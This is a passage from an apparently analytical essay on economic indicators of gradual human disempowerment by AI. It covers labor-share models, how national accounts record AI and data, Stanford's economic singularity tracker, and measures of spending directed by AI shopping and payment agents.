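These results concern average pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three groups. As AI improves, pay rises faster than GDP for people whose skills are needed to build it, such as machine learning engineers. Pay keeps pace with GDP for people whom AI helps but cannot replace, such as nurses. Pay falls in absolute terms for people whose tasks AI can do, such as routine coders and customer service staff.

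In this model, the labor share is a poor measure of such losses. The model has no capital because workers build the AI. Under competition, all income is therefore pay, and the labor share stays at 100% even as replaceable workers get poorer. If a single company controls AI, its profits push the labor share below 100%. But the monopolist also charges more for AI and sells less of it, so replaceable workers earn more than they would under competition, though total output is smaller.

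### When machines can do almost everything

*Gradual Disempowerment* adapted its wage chart from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), which breaks work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The threshold eventually passes the most complex human task in the paper's "bounded" case, but never does in its "unbounded" case.

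Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. While machines can do only some tasks, the rest need people, and labor is scarce and expensive. As machines become able to do more tasks, the same number of people crowd into the fewer that remain. Eventually some of them have to compete directly with machines, and then an hour of work earns only what it would cost to have a machine do it.

One of the paper's examples has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, with tasks that depend heavily on one another. Its formulas give the following path, where 1 is the level of pay without any automation:

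| Tasks machines can do | Output | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

The labor share starts to fall while pay is still rising, so here it gives a short warning. Pay falls by 85% between 83% and 91% automation, while output keeps growing. An observer at 83% would see record pay and a labor share well above any in the US data.

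The example holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes capital more profitable, people invest more, and the added capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. In the unbounded case, the outcome depends on how quickly machines take over the tasks that remain. With the values they use in their simulations, the long-run results are:

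| Remaining tasks automated per year | Output growth | Pay growth | Net return on capital | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 8% | settles above zero |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 40% | falls toward zero |
| 20% | 18% | none | 40% | falls toward zero |

In the paper's formal statement, the labor share rises to one in the middle case. This must be an error, because output grows faster than pay in that case. The growth rates are illustrative, but the pattern matters for measurement because the labor share can fall toward zero whether pay grows by 12% a year or never grows again. The return on capital distinguishes slow automation from fast, but only pay distinguishes the two fast cases.

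In the bounded case, pay collapses no matter how much people save. If machines can do everything within five years, pay collapses after about three in the simulation. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Pay collapses at first but starts to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated. If scarce natural resources such as minerals or land receive a tenth of income, pay peaks after about ten years even with unbounded tasks and slow automation, because capital cannot keep accumulating fast enough.

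The labor share can fall even without technical progress. *Growth, Automation and the Long Run Share of Labor* (Ray and Mookherjee, 2021) shows that capital accumulation alone can drive it to zero, because people can keep buying machines but cannot make copies of themselves. Real wages in the model could still rise indefinitely.

### Why pay might survive a vanishing share

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from AI that can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Output then keeps growing as long as computing power does. People can still earn money, because hiring them frees computers for other uses. But nobody pays a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, so pay has a ceiling. If H is the computing power needed to replicate all human workers and Q is the computing power the economy has, then:

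labor share ≤ H ÷ (Q + H)

Labor's share is at most 50% when Q equals H and at most 1% when Q is 99 times H, although the ceiling on pay in dollars is the same in both cases. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and up to 10^54 for all computers in the distant future. At those upper estimates, ten billion brains would perform about 10^28 operations per second, so labor's share would be practically zero.

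Even so, total wages in this model end up no lower than before AI. If a group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as people used to, moving them there would raise total output. In a competitive economy, all such gains have already been made, so the workers must already earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy that AI businesses want. Kulveit and colleagues expect absolute disempowerment in that situation.

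This is compatible with the collapse in the earlier table, which is measured from the peak. Pay there falls from 6.7 to 1.0, exactly its level without automation, and Restrepo likewise compares the final outcome with an economy that uses no computing power. Workers used to peak pay could still lose most of their income. The guarantee also covers only the total wage bill, so particular groups can lose. Change is gradual if computing power is the constraint, but if AI firms have spare computing power and are waiting for better algorithms, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when the right one arrives. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) concludes more cautiously that theory alone gives little basis for predicting where pay would end up.

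### Physical work, human-made goods and the incentive to automate

Bara (2025) replies in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that some essential work is physical, and that movement and handling are much harder to automate than reasoning. If machines could never do some of this work, labor's share would settle at the weight of physical work in production, say 50%. The same holds if computing power stops growing before there is enough of it to automate this work.

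If physical work can be automated but takes far more computing power than mental work, the labor share still falls to zero, only later. In Bara's example, physical tasks need ten million times as much computing power as mental ones, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. The labor share drops to 50% after about 12 years, when machines take over mental work, and to zero after about 92. The gap of roughly 80 years depends only on the ratio of computing requirements and the growth rate, but the dates themselves have little significance because the example has only about 500,000 workers. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to about 23 years. A labor share that has been stable for decades could therefore be on a plateau between two such drops.

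People might also keep paying for work because a human does it, as they do with concerts and sports. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) considers a case in which people have enough of everything machines make. They would then spend most of any extra money on human performances, and labor's share could rise toward 100%.

The essay nevertheless expects such preferences only to slow the decline. Land, historical artifacts and other scarce goods would compete for the same money. Human performances also take time to watch, and people would be less willing to spend that time as machine-made entertainment improves. Most importantly, high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as the market grew and new drinks took the rest, even though its maker could produce whatever amount was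 most profitable.

The same incentive applies to labor in general. Nottingham credits the economist Philip Trammell, who also wrote the Forethought essay, with the point that as long as human wages remain significant, they are a reason to automate the work. Korinek and Suh assume that automation advances at a fixed pace, whatever labor costs. If high wages speed it up, even an endless supply of complex tasks may not protect the labor share. Conversely, cheap labor makes automation less attractive and gives firms a reason to find new uses for people, which can stabilize the share as long as people do some tasks better or more cheaply than machines.

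### Telling automation from other causes

Automation is one explanation for the decline, but economists have several others. Autor and Kausik list globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change alongside technology. The cause matters because it determines whether the lower share comes with any gain in output that could help make up for it.

Market power lowers the labor share by raising the markup, the ratio of a product's price to its cost. If labor accounts for 65% of costs and the markup is 1.10, the labor share is 0.65 ÷ 1.10, or 59%. If the markup rises to 1.20, the share falls to 54%, even if the machines and workers stay the same.

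The labor share can fall even if it stays the same within every firm. Suppose two firms produce equal output, one with a labor share of 70% and the other with 40%, for an average of 55%. If the second grows until it produces two-thirds of their combined output, the average drops to 50%. "Superstar" firms, which sell a great deal with few employees, can lower the national labor share in this way as they grow.

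Other statistics would help to tell these causes apart. In broad terms, one would expect the following:

| Cause | Hourly pay | Markups | Return on new investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with competition | rises or falls | little change | rises, at least at first |
| More market power | lags productivity | rise within firms | little change or a fall |
| Growth of superstar firms | depends on the firm | average rises as these firms grow | high at leading firms |
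| Import competition | falls in exposed industries | flat or falling | falls in exposed industries |
| Weaker unions | falls where unions were strong | may rise as labor gets cheaper | may rise |

Markups are hard to measure because company accounts do not report the cost of producing one more unit. The return on capital is also hard to measure, because dividing profits by the value of a company's assets mixes what its machines earn with what its market position earns. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) finds that automation raises the incomes of capital owners. Market power also raises them, but investment data help to distinguish the two. Automation gives firms a reason to buy more machines, while a firm with market power can raise profits by producing less. Measuring the effects of superstar firms, imports and unions requires more detailed data on individual companies and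 industries.

The figures for 2026 fit more than one explanation. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that profit margins reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter, while pay was flat or slightly down after inflation. Those figures look like the result of market power, but investment in data centers is also booming, as one would expect with automation. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains came from a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, and that AI has so far mainly increased concentration. Profit margins also include the ordinary return on a company's capital, so they are not the same as markups. Without better estimates of markups and returns, nobody can say how much of the recent fall in the labor share each cause explains.

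### Level, speed and persistence

A low labor share means that people have lost one source of influence and rely more on others, such as ownership and government transfers, but it does not show whether those sources still give them influence.

Even a very low labor share may be weak evidence of disempowerment. In the earlier invented example, a share below 20% was strong evidence because its probability under ordinary productivity growth was only 0.02. That probability is reasonable only if people still do much of the work. Once AI can do nearly all of it, the share in Restrepo's model falls far below 20% even in a well-functioning economy. Disempowerment is most plausible in that kind of economy, but if the 0.02 rises to 0.5, the same as the probability under disempowerment, a share below 20% should not change anyone's estimate of how likely disempowerment is.

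The speed of a fall gives more evidence about its cause. Demographic change and the decline of unions usually take decades, so a drop of ten percentage points in two years would suggest automation, rising markups or a burst of inflation. If investment and the return on capital rose at the same time, automation would be the most likely cause, and pay might then collapse. A rapid fall matters for human influence mainly because it leaves people less time to arrange other sources of income before they can no longer rely on wages.

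Whether a fall in the labor share lasts helps distinguish a temporary burst of automation from a permanent change, but it takes years to find out. Ray and Mookherjee would expect ordinary saving and investment to cause a permanent fall. A recovery would show only that labor had become scarce again. People could return to well-paid jobs in companies whose important decisions they no longer make.

None of these models has a variable for whether machines do what their owners ask, so the speed and persistence of a fall, like its level, would be the same in the invented economies A and B.

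## AI's share of output and other production statistics

The labor share groups all income other than pay together, so income from a warehouse counts the same as income from an AI system that has replaced a company's managers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately. Most of the income AI generates is already part of GDP, but it is spread across the profits of companies that use AI, the sales of cloud computing providers, investment in software, and depreciation. Where it is recorded depends largely on how a company gets its AI.

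### One AI system, recorded three ways

Suppose a bookkeeping firm sells $1,000 of services to households in a year and pays its staff $600. An AI system handles the invoices. The system cost $300 to build the year before and will last three years, so it loses $100 of its value a year. To keep the example short, running it costs nothing. The firm might pay a developer $120 a year for the system, build it with its own programmers, or use one that a developer gives away:

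| | Subscription | Built in-house | Given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper's purchases of AI | $120 | none | none |
| Bookkeeper's contribution to GDP | $880 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bookkeeper's profit before depreciation | $280 | $400 | $400 |
| Developer's contribution to GDP | $120 | no separate developer | $0 |
| Who bears the $100 of depreciation | developer | bookkeeper | developer |
| GDP | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

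In all three cases, the system does the same work for the same customers, and GDP and pay are the same. But a statistician who measured AI's share of GDP by adding up what AI developers contribute would get 12% in the first case and zero in the other two.

The classification also depends on the contract. Under the rules for software, a license counts as an investment if the buyer will use it for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract count as purchases of a service. A company that switches from a license to a subscription therefore moves its AI spending from investment to everyday inputs, even if nobody at the company notices a difference. If the subscription comes from a foreign developer, the $120 is an import, and domestic GDP is $880.

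GDP misses some AI work entirely. If households that paid a bookkeeper $1,000 did their accounts with a free AI system instead, GDP would fall by $1,000 even though the accounts still got done. Economists try to measure such benefits with consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. GDP doesn't include this surplus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that the US consumer surplus from generative AI had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, equal to about half a percent of US GDP.

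### What the 2025 accounting rules change

The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook for measuring GDP. Its 2025 edition mentions AI, which the 2008 edition did not. The UN Economic and Social Council passed its resolution on the 2025 edition without a vote in June 2025 (*System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025).

*Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' guidance note behind the new treatment, defines AI as a computer program that runs a system capable of emulating human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. AI remains part of the "computer software" category of assets, but countries can report it there on a separate "of which" line. The new line shows how much AI software is owned by companies, not how much income it earns, so it falls far short of a third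 category beside labor and capital.

According to the UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the draft only encouraged countries to report AI separately. It linked the need for detailed data to the analysis of labor markets. Commenters asked how a separate line for AI assets would help with that analysis, and the drafters agreed to rewrite the passage. The drafters also added AI computing services to the description of cloud computing, so the bookkeeper's subscription would probably not appear on the AI line.

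AI built into machines is also hard to see in the accounts. In the working group's example, when a farmer buys a self-driving tractor, statisticians treat the purchase as one machine and do not try to split the price between the tractor and its software.

A larger change is that data now counts as something businesses produce, and as an asset when they use it over time, as Strassner explains in *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. To avoid counting training data twice, the working group recommends leaving its cost out of the value of AI that a company builds for itself. If programmers cost $300 and training data $200, the company records $300 of AI and $200 of data. If another company buys the same system at a price that covers both, it records $500 of AI.

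Counting data as an asset can also lower the measured labor share without any change in the economy. Suppose a business sector produces $1,000 and pays $600 to workers, some of whom spend time recording customer data. If statisticians count that data as a $50 investment, measured output rises to $1,050, but pay stays at $600 because it already included those workers' wages. The labor share falls from 60% to 57%.

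Earlier changes to accounting rules had similar effects. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that counting software, research and artistic works as investment explained the entire long-run decline in their measure of the US labor share. Their data end before the most recent drop. Still, anyone comparing labor shares or AI shares across decades needs to check that the same rules apply throughout.

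The size of the adjustment for data is uncertain too. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Valuing data as an asset* (2026) describes a trial that valued data by adding up the costs of producing it. The result depended heavily on which occupations the statisticians assumed produce data. They also had no obvious way to tell whether data had become cheaper or more expensive, so they compared three price indexes, based on wages, the cost of in-house software, and a mixture of the two. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* (2024) notes that the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the new treatment of data in 2024 but stressed that conceptual uncertainties remained.

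### From a list of assets to a share of GDP

To turn the value of AI assets into a share of GDP, statisticians would have to estimate what the assets earn each year. For machines that companies own and use themselves, economists often use a formula like this:

yearly income from an asset ≈ value of the asset × (required rate of return + rate at which it loses value)

If a country's AI systems are worth $1,000, their owners require a return of 10%, and the systems lose 30% of their value a year, their estimated earnings are about $400 a year. If they lose only 10%, the estimate is $200. Nobody has a long record of how fast AI systems lose value. The working group suggests that some may stay useful for much longer than ordinary software because they improve with experience, while others will quickly become obsolete.

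Statisticians would also have to decide whether to count hardware as AI. The working group limits AI to software for practical reasons, so chips, data centers and power plants stay in other categories, even if they exist only to run AI. If the software earns $400 and the computers it runs on earn $600, AI's income could be $400 or $1,000, depending on whether the hardware is included.

*Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, uses existing data to estimate investment in AI in EU countries. It takes official figures for investment in skills, research, data, equipment and other assets, and multiplies each by an estimate of the share that involves AI. These estimates come from patents, academic programs and workforce statistics. If a country invests $50 billion in software and the estimated share is 8%, for instance, $4 billion counts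 as investment in AI. A weakness of the method is that patents and degree courses may not track spending closely. It also doesn't measure the income from AI.

The national accounts omit some of the investment that AI requires. The World Intellectual Property Organization expects AI's lasting effects to come mostly through software, data, research and the reorganization of companies, according to Channels Television's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026). The accounts do not treat a reorganization as an asset. A company that spends a year redesigning its work around AI has higher costs that year and, if the redesign succeeds, higher profits later, which look like a return on its other assets.

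Even if statisticians solved all these problems, AI's share of GDP could still be a poor guide to how much AI does, because the share depends on price as well as quantity. If the price of AI work falls by 90% while its use grows fivefold, spending on AI falls by half. Competition could drive the price of AI close to the cost of running it, and AI systems could then make most of the decisions in an economy while accounting for only 2% of GDP. A company with a monopoly on AI could instead push the share up by charging more for the same work.

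It also matters whether the indicator measures what AI produces or what AI uses. In the invented economies A and B, for instance, AI could earn the same 30% of income, while the share of output that goes into AI operations is higher in B, at 60%. The share of output used by AI is therefore a more promising indicator than AI's share of income, but it has the same weakness as household consumption, because the people of A could also choose to put 60% of output into AI operations.

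### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Because there is no usable measure of AI's share of output, economists look for signs of AI in existing statistics. William Nordhaus proposed a set of such signs in his 2021 paper "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" He used "singularity" to mean a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply.

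The argument begins with cheap computing. If companies can easily replace labor with computers, they buy more and more of them as prices fall. Capital then takes a growing share of income. Factories can produce more capital much faster than a population can grow, so total output accelerates as well. The six tests look for different parts of this process:

- producers can readily replace labor with capital (an elasticity of substitution above one)
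- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the stock of capital is growing faster than output, and the gap is widening
- computers, software and other information capital make up a growing share of all capital
- a growing amount of productivity improvement is missing from the official accounts, so that they hide an acceleration

In an earlier version of the analysis, with data up to about 2014, only the tests for the capital share and information capital were positive, and both quantities were rising slowly. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share reaches about 80%, which would take until about 2100 at the recent rate of increase. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

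Wages also rise in that simulation, eventually by 200% a year, even as labor's share of income approaches zero. So even six positive results would not mean that workers were getting poorer, let alone that people had lost influence.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies this approach to the United States, with monthly updates. The tracker, first called the Takeoff Tracker and now the Transformation Tracker, follows twelve series that should rise if AI were causing explosive growth.

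The lab kept Nordhaus's tests for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital, and dropped the other three. Estimates of how easily capital replaces labor are hard to keep up to date and to interpret. Regular sources are hard to find for productivity growth that the official accounts miss, though the lab hopes to add a measure later. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. It would rise if companies built many data centers before these raised output much, and fall once machines could do nearly all the work, because each unit of capital should then produce more.

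These were the readings in the update of July 1, 2026:

| Series | Evidence | What the lab observes |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | neutral | near its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | neutral | no break from recent levels |
| Labor productivity growth | neutral | no break from recent levels |
| Ten-year real interest rate | mild | elevated |
| Capital share of income | strong | long upward trend continues |
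| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | neutral | flat or slightly falling |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share of any industry | neutral | flat, below an earlier peak |
| Information processing equipment as a share of business equipment | mild | back to the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | mild | rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | strong | long upward trend continues |
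| Growth in energy consumption | neutral | near its historical average |
| Growth in electricity generation | mild | slightly above its average |

Of the twelve indicators, two are rated strong, four mild and six neutral. In the June edition of its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two strong, three mild and seven neutral. Only the real interest rate changed category, from neutral to mild. The lab described it the same way both times, so it probably moved only slightly, but enough to cross a cut-off. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation in either month.

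### How the tracker grades evidence

The lab grades each series by comparing it with what chance variation might have produced:

1. Convert shares to a scale without upper or lower limits, the logit, which is the logarithm of share ÷ (1 − share). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.
2. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for the tendency of a high year to follow another high year.
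3. Use the fitted model to simulate many alternative histories, and fit the model again to each one. This accounts for uncertainty about the trend itself.
4. Simulate the years after 2019 from each refitted model, but with the trend frozen at its 2010 level.
5. Compare the average of the latest year of real data with the simulated values. At or below the 20th percentile, the series counts as contradictory evidence. From the 80th percentile it counts as mild evidence, and from the 95th as strong evidence. Anything in between is neutral.

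Freezing the trend at 2010 has a large effect on the results. Suppose a share has risen by 0.4 percentage points a year since 1997 and typically strays about 2 points from its trend. By 2026 it would be 6.4 points above its 2010 level. The cut-off for strong evidence is about 3.3 points above that level, so the series would have passed it around 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release. If the simulations had extended the trend to 2026, the same series would be in the middle of the range and count as neutral.

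The lab chose this method because it treats a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving toward one in which capital performs most of the work, but it means that a strong reading need not reflect anything new. The lab describes both of its strong series as continuing a historical upward trend, and most of the fall in labor's share, the counterpart of the rising capital share, came before generative AI.

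The number of positive readings is also weaker evidence than it seems. If nothing had changed since 2010, each series would still have a 20% chance of counting as mild or strong evidence, so about 2.4 of the twelve should do so by chance. Six did, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the series were independent. But they are not independent, because three describe the growing role of software, research and computing equipment, and a boom in that kind of investment could raise all three together.

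### The network-adjusted capital share

Two of the twelve series use the network-adjusted private capital share, which is the fraction of each dollar customers spend on a product that ends up as income for capital anywhere in the supply chain. An industry's ordinary capital share covers only its own staff and machines. If a phone maker employs few people but buys parts from suppliers that employ many, the ordinary share leaves out the suppliers' workers.

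Suppose that, out of a dollar spent on a phone, 40 cents go to the phone maker's capital, 30 cents to its workers and 30 cents to a supplier. The supplier pays 80% of what it receives to capital and 20% to labor. Capital gets another 24 cents through the supplier, so the phone's network-adjusted capital share is 64%.

Real suppliers often buy from each other. In general:

network-adjusted share of a product = its own capital share + the sum, over all suppliers, of (spending on that supplier × the supplier's network-adjusted share)

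Suppose a chip maker pays 60 cents of each dollar to capital, 20 to labor and 20 for machines, while the machine maker pays 50 cents to capital, 30 to labor and 20 for chips. Part of the money spent on each product goes to buy the other, so capital's total shares of the two have to be calculated together. If c is capital's share for chips and m is its share for machines, then c = 0.6 + 0.2m and m = 0.5 + 0.2c, which gives about 73% for chips and 65% for machines.

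Leaving aside taxes and imports, every dollar spent on a product becomes income for either labor or capital. If capital's share is 100%, nobody at any stage of the product's supply chain was paid to work on it. The lab therefore treats 100% as a sign of a full "self-replication loop", in which machines produce more machines without human help.

A factory's earnings count as capital income even if people built the factory, so an automated bakery could have a capital share of 100% while people still make its ovens. Production without human work also requires the industries that make the ovens, robots and chips to reach 100%. Electronics is a good industry to watch for this reason, because it makes many of the parts that automation needs. Higher markups also raise the capital share, even if the same people are still doing the same work.

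Going from 99% to 100% automation could matter more for growth than all the automation before it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses US supply-chain data to calculate that an economy that needed no human labor could double in about a year with today's production methods, if it concentrated on the industries that reproduce its machines. As long as production needs even a little human labor, the number of available people can keep growth far below that rate.

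### Explosive growth and human influence

Economists Jones and Tonetti find that growth accelerates slowly in their model even when machines do most tasks. The tasks that people still do, which the economists call "weak links", limit output.

Machines could take over half of all tasks without causing an unusual reading in the tracker's productivity series. Suppose a product takes ten hours of human work, divided equally among ten tasks, and over the next thirty years machines take over five of the tasks and do them instantly. The product then takes five hours, so output per hour of human work has doubled. This is growth of about 2.3% a year, close to the US average since 1947. If those five tasks included choosing products and suppliers, people could have lost a good deal of influence in the meantime.

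The speed of growth and the degree of human influence can thus vary independently. Output doubles in both of the invented economies, A and B. If that took 35 years, growth would be about 2% a year, and the tracker would show ordinary growth in both. If it took two years, the tracker would show explosive growth in both. The tracker can distinguish slow growth from fast growth, which is what the lab designed it to do.

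Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state of disempowerment in which AI operations take up almost the whole economy. That would require far more automation than the United States has today, and the flat network-adjusted shares suggest that the country is not close to it. A sudden rise in those shares would be a reason to urgently check whether owners and customers still get what they ask for. But flat shares provide little reassurance that people aren't gradually delegating decisions to AI, since that could happen at any rate of economic growth.

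### Other dashboards

The tracker is part of the AI Economic Indicators, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab project organized around five questions. The questions cover employment and wages, productivity and GDP, benefits to consumers, hiring and skills, and how people use AI. None of them covers who makes economic decisions.

The project's Canaries Dashboard comes closest. It follows employment at about 25,000 US firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year since November 2022, while in the least exposed it has grown by 2.0% a year. The dashboard also separates automation, in which people hand a whole task to AI, from augmentation, in which they work on the task with AI. Young workers' employment has tended to shrink, or to grow more slowly, where automation is common, but it shows no clear relationship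 with augmentation.

This distinction partly answers the complaint that measures of AI adoption mix empowering and disempowering uses, but it describes how people do a task rather than whether they can control the result. Someone who delegates a tax return and checks it carefully may have more control than someone who spends an hour discussing theirs with an AI system and then accepts every suggestion.

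*Tracking AI Influence*, a website based on the idea of gradual disempowerment, collects indicators of AI's influence over economic, cultural and social life, along with related news. But more influence for AI does not necessarily mean less for people, as economy A illustrates.

In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) combine figures on corporate AI investment ($252.3 billion worldwide in 2024), AI adoption, industrial robots, the electricity use of data centers, and expected changes in jobs. They present these as preconditions for an economy in which AI systems and robots share in economic decisions and actions, and state that the figures do not measure full delegation to AI agents. Measuring it would require data that does not yet exist worldwide, including records of which tasks companies delegate and how often people override the result.

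## The share of spending directed by AI agents

Production statistics can show how much work machines do, but not who decides what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggested tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision. A broader indicator is agent-directed spending, which covers purchases where an AI agent chose the product, the seller or the timing. Figures from late 2026 for AI's role in holiday shopping range from a fifth of sales to about one order in 6,000. Much of that gap comes from counting different stages of a purchase.

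### The stages of a purchase

An agent can take over a whole purchase or only part of one:

| Stage | What an agent might do | Who could count it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a need | see that the household is running out of coffee | the agent's operator |
| Setting a budget | decide how much to spend on coffee this month | the agent's operator |
| Comparing | search shops and read reviews | retailers, from visits to their websites |
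| Choosing | pick one product and one seller | the agent's operator, or a survey of users |
| Authorizing | commit to the purchase without asking | the agent's operator or a payment company |
| Paying | send the card details or a digital payment | retailers and payment companies |

Most published figures come from retailers, payment companies and the firms that sell them software. They can observe visits and payments, but usually not whether a person or an agent chose the product. If an agent picks a pair of headphones and the customer buys them on the shop's website, the shop may record an ordinary sale. If the customer picks the headphones and only asks the agent to pay, the payment company may record an agent purchase.

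The first two stages are the hardest to observe. A household that limits its agent to $600 a month for groceries still controls how much it spends, but not which groceries it gets. If the agent also decides what the household needs and how much to spend, the household controls neither.

### One household, three answers

Consider an invented household that spends $4,000 a month:

| Spending | Amount | AI involved | Agent chose | Agent paid |
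|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1,600 | no | no | no |
| Laptop: the agent picks one and the household buys it | $800 | yes | yes | no |
| Groceries: the agent picks and pays, up to a monthly limit | $600 | yes | yes | yes |
| Clothes: AI suggests several items and the household picks | $400 | yes | no | no |
| Concert tickets: the household picks and the agent pays | $200 | yes | no | yes |
| Everything else | $400 | no | no | no |
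| Share of the budget | | 50% | 35% | 20% |

A survey of shoppers would probably come close to the 50% figure, and payment records to the 20% figure. Agents direct 35% of the household's spending. Groceries, 15% of the budget, are the only purchases that no one in the household reviews.

The share also depends on which spending it is measured against. Suppose the household buys the laptop, groceries, clothes and tickets online, for $2,000 in total. Agent-directed spending is then 70% of its online spending.

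### Businesses, and agents that pay agents

Businesses also buy things through agents, and adding their purchases to those of households counts some goods twice. In the bread economy from the first section, suppose the baker's agent buys flour for $4 and a household's agent buys the bread for $10. Agents have then directed $14 of spending in an economy with a GDP of $10. Household and business purchases therefore need separate shares, each calculated from its own total. Whether AI also manages the bakery is a separate question.

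The card company Visa distinguishes consumer-sized purchases, such as a flight that an agent books for someone, from small payments between pieces of software, often for data or computing power. Payments between pieces of software can form long chains. Suppose a household's agent pays a travel company's agent $500 for a trip, the travel company's agent pays a hotel's agent $450, and the hotel's agent pays a laundry's agent $50. The payments add up to $1,000, but the household has bought a $500 trip. If a broker's agent joins the chain and passes on $480, the total rises to $1,480 for the same trip.

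Payment records can count a single transaction twice. According to Visa's head of crypto, converting $100 of one stablecoin (a digital token that usually tracks the dollar) into another on a particular exchange shows up as $200 of volume (Fortune, 2024). Growth in agent payments may therefore mean that agents are buying more, or only that money goes through more transfers.

### What shopping agents bought in late 2026

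The broadest figures come from Salesforce, which sells software to retailers. It forecast $75.8 billion in "AI-driven" sales for Cyber Week, the shopping period around Black Friday, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). Hale's *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (2026) reports that Salesforce expected total sales of $357 billion, so AI would play some part in about 21% of sales. The forecast is for sales influenced by AI and doesn't show how often an agent made the choice.

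Surveys and website visits also measure the early stages. In a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians, 20% used AI as the first stop when shopping and 37% had tried a personal AI agent, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose by 91% in a year. This figure measures growth in visits, not purchases, and doesn't show what share of visits came from AI. If total visits stayed the same, that share could have risen from 1% to 2%, or from 20% to 38%.

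More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (0.016%), according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026). The true share may be higher, because an agent that works through a customer's own browser and account can look like the customer.

AI agents are spreading quickly. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse placed 53% of AI agent orders in data from Forter, a fraud prevention company, according to The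 Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026).

Most of those accounts probably bought nothing on Black Friday. If shoppers placed a hypothetical 100 million orders, agents placed about 16,000 of them and Muse about 8,600, which is less than one order per thousand Muse accounts.

A low share can still grow quickly. Going from 0.016% to 60%, the level in the two invented economies, takes about 12 doublings. That would take 12 years if the share doubled every year, or three years if it doubled every three months. Many people already let AI narrow down their options, so letting it complete the purchase may not be a large change for them.

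### Payments over x402

Payments between machines are easier to count because some appear on public blockchains. The most widely used system is x402, named after the web status code "402 Payment Required". A program requests something from a server, such as a piece of data, and the server replies with a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed authorization, and an intermediary checks the authorization and records the payment.

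Nothing in this process requires AI. An ordinary script that buys the same data every hour leaves the same kind of record as an agent that decided it needed the data. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, tried to separate them:

| Payments since May 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All payments through known x402 intermediaries | $52.7 million |
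| After removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers | $25.6 million |
| Could plausibly come from agents | about $1.9 million |
| Meets a stricter test for agents | about $0.15 million |

A payer passes the looser test if its payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The stricter test also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public registry of agents or payments to more than one seller. These criteria are educated guesses. Hodge acknowledges that an agent buying repeatedly from one service at a fixed price would fail both tests. A script that pays varying prices could also pass the looser one.

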